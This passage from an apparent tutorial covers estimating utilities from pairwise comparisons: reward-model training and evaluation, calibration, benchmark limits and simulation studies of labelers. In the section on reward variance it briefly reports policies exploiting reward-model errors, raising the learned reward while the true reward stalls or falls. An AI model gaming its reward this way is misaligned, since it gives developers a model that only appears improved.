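A model can predict labels well without having the right weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats these as separate goals. It proves that without noise, a moderate number of comparisons is enough to predict new ones drawn from the same source. Even then, recovering the weights can be impossible, because many sets of weights may agree on every pair the source is likely to supply. With noise, predicting which response is truly better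 also becomes very hard in the worst case, where nearly all pairs are almost tied. The results are more encouraging if the pairs are varied enough, or if the developer can choose which pairs to label. An analyst should therefore be wary of treating a fitted weight as a measure of what people value.

A weighted sum also can't represent a taste for answers of medium length unless the analyst adds a feature for it. With a Gaussian process, the analyst doesn't have to choose a formula. They assume only that similar responses tend to have similar utilities, and specify how quickly the correlation between utilities falls as the responses' features diverge. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied this idea to comparisons in 2005. Suppose utilities have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, answer A's utility is known to be 1.0, and a new answer's utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's. The prediction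 for the new answer is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the correlation is only 0.1, the prediction is 0.1, with a standard deviation of almost 1.0, which is close to the prior.

The main reason to use this method is that these error ranges show where the estimate is guesswork. Comparisons, unlike direct measurements, don't give an exact formula for the ranges, so the method in Stanford's slides finds the most probable utilities and then approximates the uncertainty around them with a bell curve. The computation grows with the cube of the number of responses, so going from 1,000 responses to 80,000, roughly the number in HelpSteer3's 40,000 pairs, multiplies it by 512,000. Gaussian processes therefore suit small problems with well-chosen features.

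### The reward model

A reward model also computes utility as a weighted sum of features, but it learns the features as well as the weights. Developers start from a language model that is already trained. For each token in a text, the model computes a long list of numbers, and it normally uses the final token's list to calculate the probabilities of the next token. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the length of this list as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. Developers replace the part that calculates the probabilities with a scalar head, a single set of weights that turns the final token's list into one number. That number, r(x, y), is the estimated utility.

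Training uses the same likelihood as the fixed list, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. For each comparison the loss is

−log logistic(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, other response))

If the two outputs are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. During training, the gradient pushes the preferred response's output up and the other's down, each in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.12 when the preferred response is ahead by 2 and 0.88 when it is behind by 2, so labels to which the model gave low probability change it most.

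When labelers disagree about a pair, training can still settle on a reward gap that matches how often they prefer each option. Suppose they prefer A to B in 62 of 100 comparisons. When the reward model scores A about 0.5 above B, each of the 62 labels for A contributes a gradient of 0.38 toward widening the gap, and each of the 38 labels for B contributes a gradient of 0.62 toward narrowing it. Both totals are about 23.6, so the gap stops changing.

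In real data, though, most pairs have only one label. A network with billions of adjustable numbers could memorise every winner and keep widening the gaps between winners' and losers' scores, as happens with an undefeated item. Developers limit this mainly by stopping training early. Lambert says the most common practice is a single pass through the data. However, in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models and datasets, and eight of the 18 best had made two passes. One pass is a sensible default, but it is worth testing against two.

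Long rankings yield many more pairs than short ones, so developers average the loss within each prompt to keep long rankings from dominating training. For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between two responses' scores when labelers had expressed a stronger preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Using preference strength did help in Nvidia's experiments, however.

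The starting model matters at least as much as these details. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged mathematics better than models ten times their size built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Tülu 3 70B. No trend in the comparison data explained this, but Qwen models are good at mathematics, and the skill apparently carries over to reward models built on them. Training data mattered more for other skills. One dataset helped most on safety and another on factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average for every starting model.

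### Three checks on new data

The first check is pairwise accuracy on comparisons held out of training. If accuracy is much higher on the training pairs, the model has memorised them. For a fixed list of items, the analyst holds out individual comparisons, because an item with no comparisons left in the training data would have no estimate. A reward model has to score responses to prompts that were not in its training data, so the analyst should hold out whole prompts.

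Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher output, so it doesn't measure whether the gaps between outputs are the right size. Doubling every output leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a predicted preference probability of 73% to 88%. The size of the gaps matters in fine-tuning, which maximizes the estimated utility minus a weighted KL penalty, because doubling the utilities has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight.

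The second check, calibration, tests the size of the gaps. Among all pairs for which the model predicts a 70% chance of a win, the favoured response should win about 70%. Suppose the results on 1,000 held-out pairs are as follows:

| Pairs | Average prediction | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 62% |
| 300 | 80% | 72% |
| 200 | 95% | 80% |

The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of pairs. Here it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.4 percentage points. The model is overconfident on pairs where it predicts a clear preference, and dividing all its outputs by a constant would remove much of the error without changing the order of any pair. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of questions with known right answers, but the correlation was imperfect,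 so neither measure can replace the other.

Both checks can look good while the model fails on anything unlike its training data. The third check therefore tests the model on new kinds of prompt, such as programming questions when the training data had none. The source of the responses matters too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, which they treated as the truth. One model, trained only on responses from a public dataset, correctly ordered 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs written by the policy they planned to fine-tune. Another, trained only on the policy's own responses, correctly ordered 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. A developer who tested both models only on the public dataset would have picked the first, which was worse at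 judging the policy's responses.

### How high accuracy can go

Noise in the test labels puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. For each pair, even a reward model that knows the true utilities can do no better than predict the better response, and it will match the label only as often as labelers choose that response. If p is this probability, two labelers who share the same utility agree when both choose the better response or both choose the worse one, which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)². For the running example this gives:

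| Pair | A perfect model matches one label | Two labelers agree | A perfect model matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% | 53% | 68% |
| B and C | 62% | 53% | 68% |
| A and C | 73% | 61% | 82% |
| C and D | 82% | 70% | 91% |
| B and D | 88% | 79% | 96% |
| A and D | 92% | 86% | 98% |
| Average | 77% | 67% | 84% |

A reward model with 75% accuracy in this setting would be close to perfect, and one with 90% should make the developer suspect that test data had leaked into training. A good reward model also normally agrees with labelers more often than they agree with each other, because its predictions contain no noise, while any two labelers can both make random mistakes.

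In real data p is unknown, but if the agreement rate is a, the ceiling is at least a and at most (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2, which it reaches when all pairs are equally hard. For the running example the limits are 67% and 79%. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so their limits are 73% and 84%, assuming that they shared one utility and made independent mistakes.

The ceiling on accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. If the test contained only A–B and B–C, a perfect model would score 62%. Accuracies from two datasets are therefore hard to compare when the pairs in one are closer in utility than those in the other. A reward model's accuracy may also fall over successive rounds of collection just because the policy has stopped producing bad answers.

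Below the ceiling, accuracy measured against noisy labels distorts the accuracy that matters, which Ge and colleagues define by the true utilities. Suppose one reward model gets only the close pair A and B in the wrong order, and another gets only C and D wrong. By the true utilities, both order five of six pairs correctly, or 83%. Against the labels, the first scores 73% and the second 66%. In this case the distortion is useful, because putting D above C, a gap of 1.5, is a worse mistake than putting B above A, a gap of 0.5. Collecting three labels per test pair and using the majority raises the ceiling from 77% to 84%. The main public benchmarks remove most of the noise by using questions with a known right answer.

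### Benchmarks and the fine-tuned model

*RewardBench* (2024), the test in Nvidia's experiments, uses pairs of responses on chat, reasoning and safety, a format that later benchmarks followed. Reward models soon scored above 90% on it. *RewardBench 2* is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from chatbot users. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If a model ranks the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it succeeds on only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of these prompts.

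Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The best model that Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A separate category uses prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gap between two right answers such as "red" and "green". The labels for factual accuracy may contain errors, because Malik and colleagues relied on two language models agreeing about whether a response was correct, with spot checks by people.

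Developers use such benchmarks to choose a reward model for fine-tuning, so the scores should predict the fine-tuned model's quality. The first RewardBench did poorly at this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after fine-tuning.

How well a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its usefulness depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Most of those tests, like the benchmark, have answers that a program can check, so the correlation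 might be lower for open-ended writing.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to fine-tune a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this stage, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had a different starting model from the policy's, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct when the policy came from Tülu 3. Results were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used in fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

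Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. Fine-tuning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the rewards give little signal for fine-tuning, even if they rank the responses perfectly. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn from the policy.

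Suppose the policy writes A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D. A reward model that outputs the true utilities, 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for these three and −1.5 for D, has a variance of 0.167. Another that outputs 1.0, 0.95, 0.9 and −1.5 has the same order and overall range, but its variance is 100 times smaller because nearly all of the range lies between D and the other three answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, other things being equal. For a variance 100 times smaller, this minimum time is 4.6 times longer. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it needs only the right order to pick the top response. This fits the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found for this method.

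To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. They trained five on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and the public dataset. They made the sixth by compressing the true rewards, so that it ranked every pair correctly but gave the two responses similar rewards. This perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

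These correlations are rough because they come from only six reward models, and the negative one depends heavily on the sixth, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. They note that the correlation with accuracy is not always negative and can vary with the reward models considered. The experiments also covered only a few passes. With longer training, the gain in true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could even reverse, as the policy exploited their errors. The result is best read as adding a second requirement alongside accuracy. In another experiment, with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but the true reward didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every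 policy.

Three papers try to build better predictors of fine-tuning results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that pairwise accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although some do no harm to fine-tuning and a few help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, weighting mistakes by their likely harm usually gave a higher correlation with the fine-tuned model's performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted fine-tuning results poorly, while a score that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95 with those results on HelpSteer3 data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own test of individual users' preferences predicts fine-tuning results better than other benchmarks do.

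The last two papers each tested their own measure, and other groups would need to confirm the results on different policies. Until then, a developer can use a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, measure accuracy and variance on responses from the policy she intends to train, and decide between the remaining candidates with short fine-tuning runs.

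## Simulating comparisons from a known utility to test ranking recovery

An analyst can't observe human labelers' true utilities. She can test her estimates on new labels, but a model can predict labels well and still have the utilities wrong. In a simulation, she chooses the utilities herself, generates noisy labels from them, gives the method only the labels, and compares its estimates with the utilities she chose. *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking policies by success rate, uses synthetic data because it lets researchers check how often a ranking algorithm makes false claims, which they generally can't do with real data.

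With a simulation, an analyst can also find out in a few seconds whether her code works, roughly how many labels she needs, or which of two methods comes closer to the truth.

### The procedure

```
for each seed from 1 to R:
    choose a true utility u for every response
    repeat n times:
        draw a pair (i, j)
        p = logistic((u[i] - u[j]) / s)
        draw a random number r between 0 and 1
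        record "i wins" if r < p, otherwise "j wins"
    fit the method to the records, without showing it u
    compare the estimates with u
report the average result and its uncertainty
```

A seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator. Each new seed produces a new sequence of random numbers, and reusing a seed produces the same sequence again.

The true utility can be any rule that gives each response a number. Random scores are enough for a fixed list of items. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) draws scores for 5 to 25 items from a truncated normal distribution and simulates 5 to 30 comparisons per item. If the method must predict the utilities of unseen responses, the true utility has to depend on features of the responses. *ABC-Align* (2026) gives each item 20 random features and computes its utility as a weighted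 sum of them, with random weights.

A Gaussian process produces smooth, curved functions instead. Suppose A and B are similar enough for their utilities to have a correlation of 0.8. The computer draws two independent numbers from a standard bell curve, uses the first as A's utility, and sets B's utility to 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Draws of 1.0 and −0.5 give the utilities in the running example, 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B.

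Neural networks can represent more complicated utilities. An analyst can give a network random weights, or she can treat an existing reward model as the true utility, as Sun and colleagues did. Using a reward model lets her simulate comparisons of real text. She should include at least one true utility that her method can't represent exactly, because a linear method, for example, will do well when the true utility is linear.

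The next choice is how to turn utility gaps into labels. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model because the simulation requires a known ranking, a single setting for the noise, and closer items that are harder to tell apart. The noise setting ranges from labels that are all coin flips to labels that are all correct. *ResponseRank* (2025) produces one set of labels without errors, one from the Bradley–Terry model, and one from a drift-diffusion model. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so the simulation also yields a response time, which tends to be longer when the utilities are close.

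### One round by hand

Here is one round of the running example, with one label per pair:

| Pair | Probability that the better one wins | Random number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.622 | 0.71 | B |
| B and C | 0.622 | 0.35 | B |
| A and C | 0.731 | 0.52 | A |
| C and D | 0.818 | 0.08 | C |
| B and D | 0.881 | 0.64 | B |
| A and D | 0.924 | 0.90 | A |

B wins three comparisons, A two, C one and D none. Since B is undefeated and D winless, maximum likelihood gives infinite estimates, so the analyst adds a penalty. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the estimates are 0.80 for B, 0.26 for A, −0.26 for C and −0.80 for D. Only A and B are in the wrong order, so five of the six pairs are right and Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

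One round is too few to judge the method. With one label per pair, the fitted order is fully correct only when all six labels agree with the true order, which happens in about 19% of rounds (the product of the six probabilities). In about 36% of rounds, at least two responses have the same number of wins and therefore the same estimate. Averaged over all possible rounds, tau is 0.56. With ten labels per pair, the fitted order is fully correct in roughly 63% of rounds.

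In this example, tau varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the average over R rounds has a typical error of 0.31/√R. That is 0.10 for 10 rounds, 0.03 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) recommends choosing enough rounds to make this error acceptably small, and reporting it with the results. To detect a difference of 0.05 between two methods, an analyst needs about 300 rounds if each method gets its own labels. Fewer are usually enough if both methods get the same labels, because an unlucky set of labels then tends to lower tau for both.

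Estimating the rate of a rare event also takes many rounds. *AnyRank* uses 200 rounds to check that a method's rate of false claims stays below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere from 2% to 8%.

### Measuring how much the method recovered

There are several ways to compare the estimates with the truth, and they can disagree about which method is best. Suppose three methods give these estimates for the running example, where the true utilities are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −1.5:

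| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for A, B, C, D | 0.70, 0.75, 0.05, −1.50 | 1.00, 0.50, −0.80, −0.70 | 0.20, 0.10, 0, −0.30 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Best response found | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical error in utility | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Method 1 has by far the smallest error in the utilities, yet it is the only one that ranks the wrong response first. Method 3 gets the whole order right but shrinks every gap between utilities to a fifth of its true size. A developer who only wants the best of several responses could use Method 2 or 3. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps, so the utilities from Method 3 would need rescaling first.

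Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Some papers instead report a tau distance, which is the share of pairs in the wrong order, so 0 is perfect.

The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It penalises a response more heavily for moving several places. If the true order is A, B, C, D, the orders B, A, D, C and B, C, A, D both have two pairs wrong and a tau of 0.33, but their Spearman correlations are 0.6 and 0.4, because the second order moves A down two places.

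Top-k recovery is the share of the true best k responses that the method also puts in its top k. All three methods find the top two, although Method 1 does not rank the best response first. The difficulty depends mostly on the score gap between items k and k + 1, so *Spectral MLE* (2015) draws random scores but fixes that gap.

Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, so the analyst has to centre both lists by subtracting each list's average before measuring the error. The table shows the square root of the average squared error after centring. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) points out that a small squared error doesn't guarantee the most accurate ranking, because it can hide a large error in one item. The largest single error is a better guide, because the order must be correct if every estimate is within half the smallest true gap. In the running example, half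 the smallest gap is 0.25, and Method 1's estimate for A is off by 0.30.

None of these measures is enough alone. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) reports the error in predicted win probabilities alongside tau, over 1,000 rounds. Together, the two measures would reveal a wrong order or gaps of the wrong size between items.

Ties in the true ranking need separate treatment because two estimates are almost never exactly equal. *Scorio.jl* (2026), a software package for ranking systems by their right and wrong answers, simulated 11 systems, two of which were equally good. With 32 trials per task, every method except Elo scored 0.991 on a version of tau that adjusts for ties. That is the highest score a ranking without ties can get here, so these methods missed the tie but ordered every other pair correctly. To recover ties, an analyst has to decide how close two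 estimates must be to count as equal.

### Simulations that test a theory or a bias

Shah and colleagues used simulations to check their theory of how estimation error shrinks with more labels. They drew true scores between −1 and 1, centred them, added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and fitted the Thurstone model that had produced the labels. At these settings, the better of two random items wins a little over 70% of the time, which is plausible for people. The squared error, averaged over 20 rounds, was inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, as the theory predicted.

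A second set of simulations, with 40 rounds per result, also used true scores built from the worst cases in the paper's proofs. This is a demanding test because a method that does well on random scores may still fail on scores chosen to defeat it.

To study unfair judging, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024), in *Fair Pairs*, simulated two groups of 200 people with the same distribution of skill, then lowered the perceived skill of one group. They generated labels from perceived skill using the Bradley–Terry model, but scored each method against true skill. They chose the spread of scores so that the more skilled person won 75% of comparisons on average, and the favoured group also won 75%.

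More labels don't solve this problem. In the running example, if labelers unfairly take 0.7 off A's utility, it drops from 1.0 to 0.3, below B's 0.5. The fit sometimes puts A first by luck when there are few labels, but with unlimited labels it always puts B first, and tau settles at 0.67.

Ahnert and colleagues also varied who took part. In each step they selected a fifth of the people and paired them at random. They selected people evenly, took three times as many from the disadvantaged group, or favoured those who already ranked highly. After 500 steps, or about 20,000 comparisons, they took the median of ten rounds. They measured error as

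√(sum of squared skill gaps over wrongly ordered pairs ÷ sum of squared skill gaps over all pairs)

so that confusing two very different people costs more than confusing two similar ones. By this measure, Method 1 in the table above scores 0.13 and Method 2 scores 0.40, although their tau is the same.

Selecting more people from the disadvantaged group sometimes seemed to help because RankCentrality, a common ranking method, pushed members of that group towards both ends of the ranking. This put more of them near the top without making the ranking more accurate, and the effect faded as comparisons accumulated.

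Among the methods that did not correct the ranking afterward, Fairness-Aware PageRank had the lowest error whenever the judging was biased. It gives each group an equal share of the total ranking weight, which suits a simulation where the groups are equally skilled.

The researchers then tried the methods on real comparisons, in which crowd workers had picked the older-looking of two faces. The true ages were known, and workers tended to judge women younger than men of the same age. Fairness-Aware PageRank did worse than the other methods, both overall and in the difference between groups. Ahnert and colleagues give two reasons. The real bias was much smaller than the simulated one, with the favoured group winning 62.7% of comparisons instead of 75%, and the women in the photographs really were younger on average, so the method's assumption that the groups were equal was false. The simulation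 had favoured methods that shared its assumptions. A neural network method that had done well in the simulation also lost its advantage on the real data, possibly because each real pair had only one label.

### Simulated teachers for robots

In robot control, the truth is often available as a reward that a programmer wrote, such as points for walking forward. Many early experiments simulated a teacher who always preferred the clip with the higher total reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and added five departures from perfect judgement:

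- The teacher chooses with Bradley–Terry noise.
- She puts more weight on the end of a clip. Each earlier step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, so a step 20 steps before the end counts 12% as much as the last one.
- She skips a pair if neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
- She calls it a tie if the clips are nearly equal.
- She gives the wrong label 10% of the time.

B-Pref's mistaken teacher flips 10% of labels. Because random answers are right half the time, this is equivalent to answering at random on 20% of pairs, twice the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed.

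Lee and colleagues tested one departure from a perfect teacher at a time on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They divided each agent's true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, and on the arm tasks they used success rates. The two algorithms they tested, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, did fairly well with teachers who were always right, who skipped pairs or who declared ties, but often did poorly with noisy or mistaken teachers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties worked better than a perfect teacher who always had to choose. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be less than fully confident in each label, didn't help with wrong labels.

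An experiment with only the perfect teacher would not have shown most of this. But each imperfect teacher has just one fault, and the researchers acknowledge that none of them may match a real person. The noise setting is also hard to interpret, because how much disagreement it produces depends on the size of the rewards.

Later work has reused these teachers. *RIME* (2024) sets the threshold for a tie at 10% of the total reward the current policy earns on average over a clip of the same length, so the threshold rises as the policy improves.

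### Checking simulated labelers against people

Open-ended text has no programmer-written reward to serve as the truth. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models as simulated labelers to find out, without paying for human labels each time, which training methods work best, and they checked the results against people. They created 13 simulated labelers by varying the model and the instructions, and flipped 25% of the labels used in training. The pool without flips agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, while another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time.

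A more important check was whether methods ranked the same way with simulated labelers as with human ones. The researchers trained methods on simulated labels and judged the results with simulated labelers, then repeated the process with people at both stages. Across 11 systems, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, equivalent to two swaps between neighbours. Some contrasts were easy, such as GPT-4 against a model that had not been fine-tuned. Among only the systems the researchers had trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

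One of the swaps was large. With simulated labelers, ChatGPT won 61.4% of its comparisons with a fixed rival, while the best model fine-tuned with PPO won 46.8%. With human labelers, the PPO model was slightly ahead, winning 55.1% compared with ChatGPT's 52.9%. So a simulation can get most of the order right and still be wrong about how far apart two methods are.

To reproduce the results obtained with people, the simulator had to match how much their labels varied as well as their most common choices. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as the whole pool did, but it scored only 0.10 on a measure of how much labelers vary, compared with 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the pool with flipped labels. Optimising too hard against the reward model eventually made responses worse with labels from people or from that noisy pool, but not with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. The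 GPT-4 labels also made a method that picks the best of 1,024 responses look much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people.

But the noise that made the simulator more realistic also made its labels worse for training a model to release. PPO on those labels produced a model that won 43% of human comparisons, no better than the 44% it won before training. Training on the GPT-4 labels raised this to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%.

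### How a simulation misleads

The most common problem is fitting the same model that generated the data. Researchers who reconstruct images from physical measurements call this an inverse crime, a term that *The inverse crime* traces to work on wave scattering. For example, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, want to learn how hard people find it to change things like their income or address after a bank refuses them a loan. They drew a strength for each feature between 0 and 1, produced labels with the Bradley–Terry model, fitted the same model, and recovered the strengths with little error. This shows that the algorithm works when its assumption is true, but not that people's judgements follow the model, since they surveyed no people. Their error should also be compared with a baseline, since guessing 0.5 for every feature already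 gives an average squared error of only 0.083.

Using the same model to generate and fit the data is fine for a first test. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a medical imaging technique, treats this as a natural starting point but recommends an independent generator after that. For comparisons, the generator should break an assumption that matters, for example by making some labelers careless or adding near-copies of a response. Replacing logistic noise with normal noise isn't enough, because the two curves are almost identical.

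It could also make judgements depend on the order of the pair. Magnot (2026), in *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons*, writes the reported strength of preference for i over j as

u(i) − u(j) + s(i) + s(j) + noise

where the s terms distort the scale. If they are 0.3 for both A and B, the value before noise is 1.1 when the labeler judges A against B, and 0.1 when she judges B against A. She leans towards whichever response she judges first, although A is better. With logistic noise, A wins 75% of the time in one direction and 48% in the other. An analyst can use such data to see whether her method copes when most pairs appear in only one direction.

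The damage from a wrong noise model is hard to predict. *Human irrationality* (2021) studied the related problem of inferring people's goals from their actions, using simulated people with various biases. Wrongly assuming the default noise model harmed inference far more than the biases did when they were modelled correctly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that tiny, adversarially chosen errors in the model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable assumptions the damage grows only in proportion to the model's error. An analyst should therefore test violations of different sizes to find where her method fails.

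Noise-free labels are useful only as a first test. If the code confuses winners with losers, an error-free simulation gives a tau of −1, which exposes the bug. But these labels contain no information about the size of the gaps in utility, and they can't show whether a method overreacts to mistakes. Repeating the simulation at several noise levels, including one higher than the analyst expects, addresses both problems.

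Very wide utility gaps have nearly the same effect as removing the noise, and they are easier to overlook. If all four utilities in the running example were four times larger, every label would be correct in 76% of rounds instead of 19%. In *ABC-Align*, the weights and features produce utility gaps with a standard deviation of about 6.3, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise reverses only about 2.5% of labels, although the paper describes about 30% of pairs as ambiguous. Judging by their agreement rate, InstructGPT's labelers each picked the less popular response about 16% of the time. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing a spread of utilities that reproduces an agreement rate measured on people, and by reporting how often simulated labels contradict the true utilities.

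Finally, an analyst can overstate how well her method recovers the ranking if she tunes it against the true ranking, which she could never do with human data. Suppose she tries ten equally good settings of the penalty, tests each on ten fresh rounds of the running example, and reports the best. The tau she reports will average 0.71, although the setting's true average is 0.56. She should choose settings by how well they predict held-out labels, as she would with real data, and then measure tau on new seeds.

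The same applies to choices about the simulation itself. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that researchers can make almost any method look superior if they adjust the conditions, competing methods or measures after seeing the results. Researchers should settle these choices in advance and give every method the same amount of tuning. One limitation of B-Pref is that it optimised the settings separately for each task, which a developer with a new task and few labels may not be able to do.

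### What a successful simulation leaves open

A successful simulation is evidence that the method recovers the utilities if labels arise in the way simulated. Running more rounds won't show whether people's labels arise that way. A failed simulation is often more informative, because a method that can't recover the order from plentiful labels with well-behaved noise is unlikely to do better with people's labels.

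One way to get closer to real conditions is to add noise to real labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) did this with a reward model's training data. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 53.2% when all of them were. This method measures the effect of extra noise on real text, but it can't measure the noise already in the labels or a bias that most labelers share.

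People can also disagree with the labels that a simulation treats as correct. *PADMÉ* (2026) created pairs with synthetic labels for testing AI judges, and had three people judge 150 of them. The majority agreed with the synthetic label on 73.3% of the pairs, and on 84.6% of those that survived automatic filtering. Even after filtering, a method that recovered the synthetic labels perfectly would have disagreed with the majority on about 15% of the pairs.

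AlpacaFarm provides stronger evidence that simulated results carry over to human comparisons, because it repeated the whole experiment with people. However, the 2023 experiment used fairly simple single-turn instructions, one small starting model and a small group of crowd workers who seemed to favour longer answers. Other prompts, models and labelers would need to be checked separately.

Before relying on a simulation, an analyst can run a small pilot with people and compare the two sets of labels on how often labelers agree, how often they change their choice when the responses swap sides, and how often their choices form cycles. If the cycles persist as labels accumulate, there is no true order to recover. The fitting algorithm will still return one utility for each response, and a simulation that always starts from a single utility cannot reveal the problem.

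## Choosing which pairs to compare and how many

Some pairs need far more labels than others. In the running example, labelers choose A over B 62% of the time, so it takes about 43 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time. They choose A over D 92% of the time, so a majority of three labels is right 98% of the time.

If p is the probability that a labeler picks the better response, the majority is right 95% of the time with about

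labels = 2.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − 0.5)²

For close pairs, with the noise scale set to 1, the number of labels needed to identify the better option 95% of the time is roughly 11 divided by the square of the utility gap. Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels, and a gap of 0.1 takes more than 1,000. Reaching 99% accuracy takes about twice as many labels as 95%. If a tenth of the answers are random, a pair with a gap of 0.5 needs 53 labels instead of 43.

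The developer doesn't know the gap in advance, so she has to choose the smallest gap worth detecting and plan the number of labels around it. Paying for 43 labels to tell A and B apart is a waste if she would be equally happy to ship either.

### Many items and the comparison graph

With more than two items, comparisons also provide indirect evidence. If labelers compare A with B and B with C, the results say something about A and C. How far this helps depends on the comparison graph, which analysts summarise in a table of numbers called the Laplacian. Each item's diagonal entry is the share of all comparisons that include it. The entry for two different items is minus the share of comparisons between them. If labelers compare only neighbours in the chain A–B–C–D, and each pair gets a third of the budget, the Laplacian is

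```
        A      B      C      D
A     1/3   -1/3     0      0
B    -1/3    2/3   -1/3     0
C      0    -1/3    2/3   -1/3
D      0      0    -1/3    1/3
```

The second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ₂, matters most. Suppose the estimates are wrong by 0.65 for A, 0.27 for B, −0.27 for C and −0.65 for D, so the squared errors add up to 1. We can detect these errors only through the gaps between compared items, which are wrong by just 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38. The average squared error in the gaps is 0.195. This is λ₂, the smallest average that errors of the same total size can produce, leaving out a constant added to every item. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, λ₂ is zero, because all the estimates in one piece can shift by the same amount without changing any compared gap.

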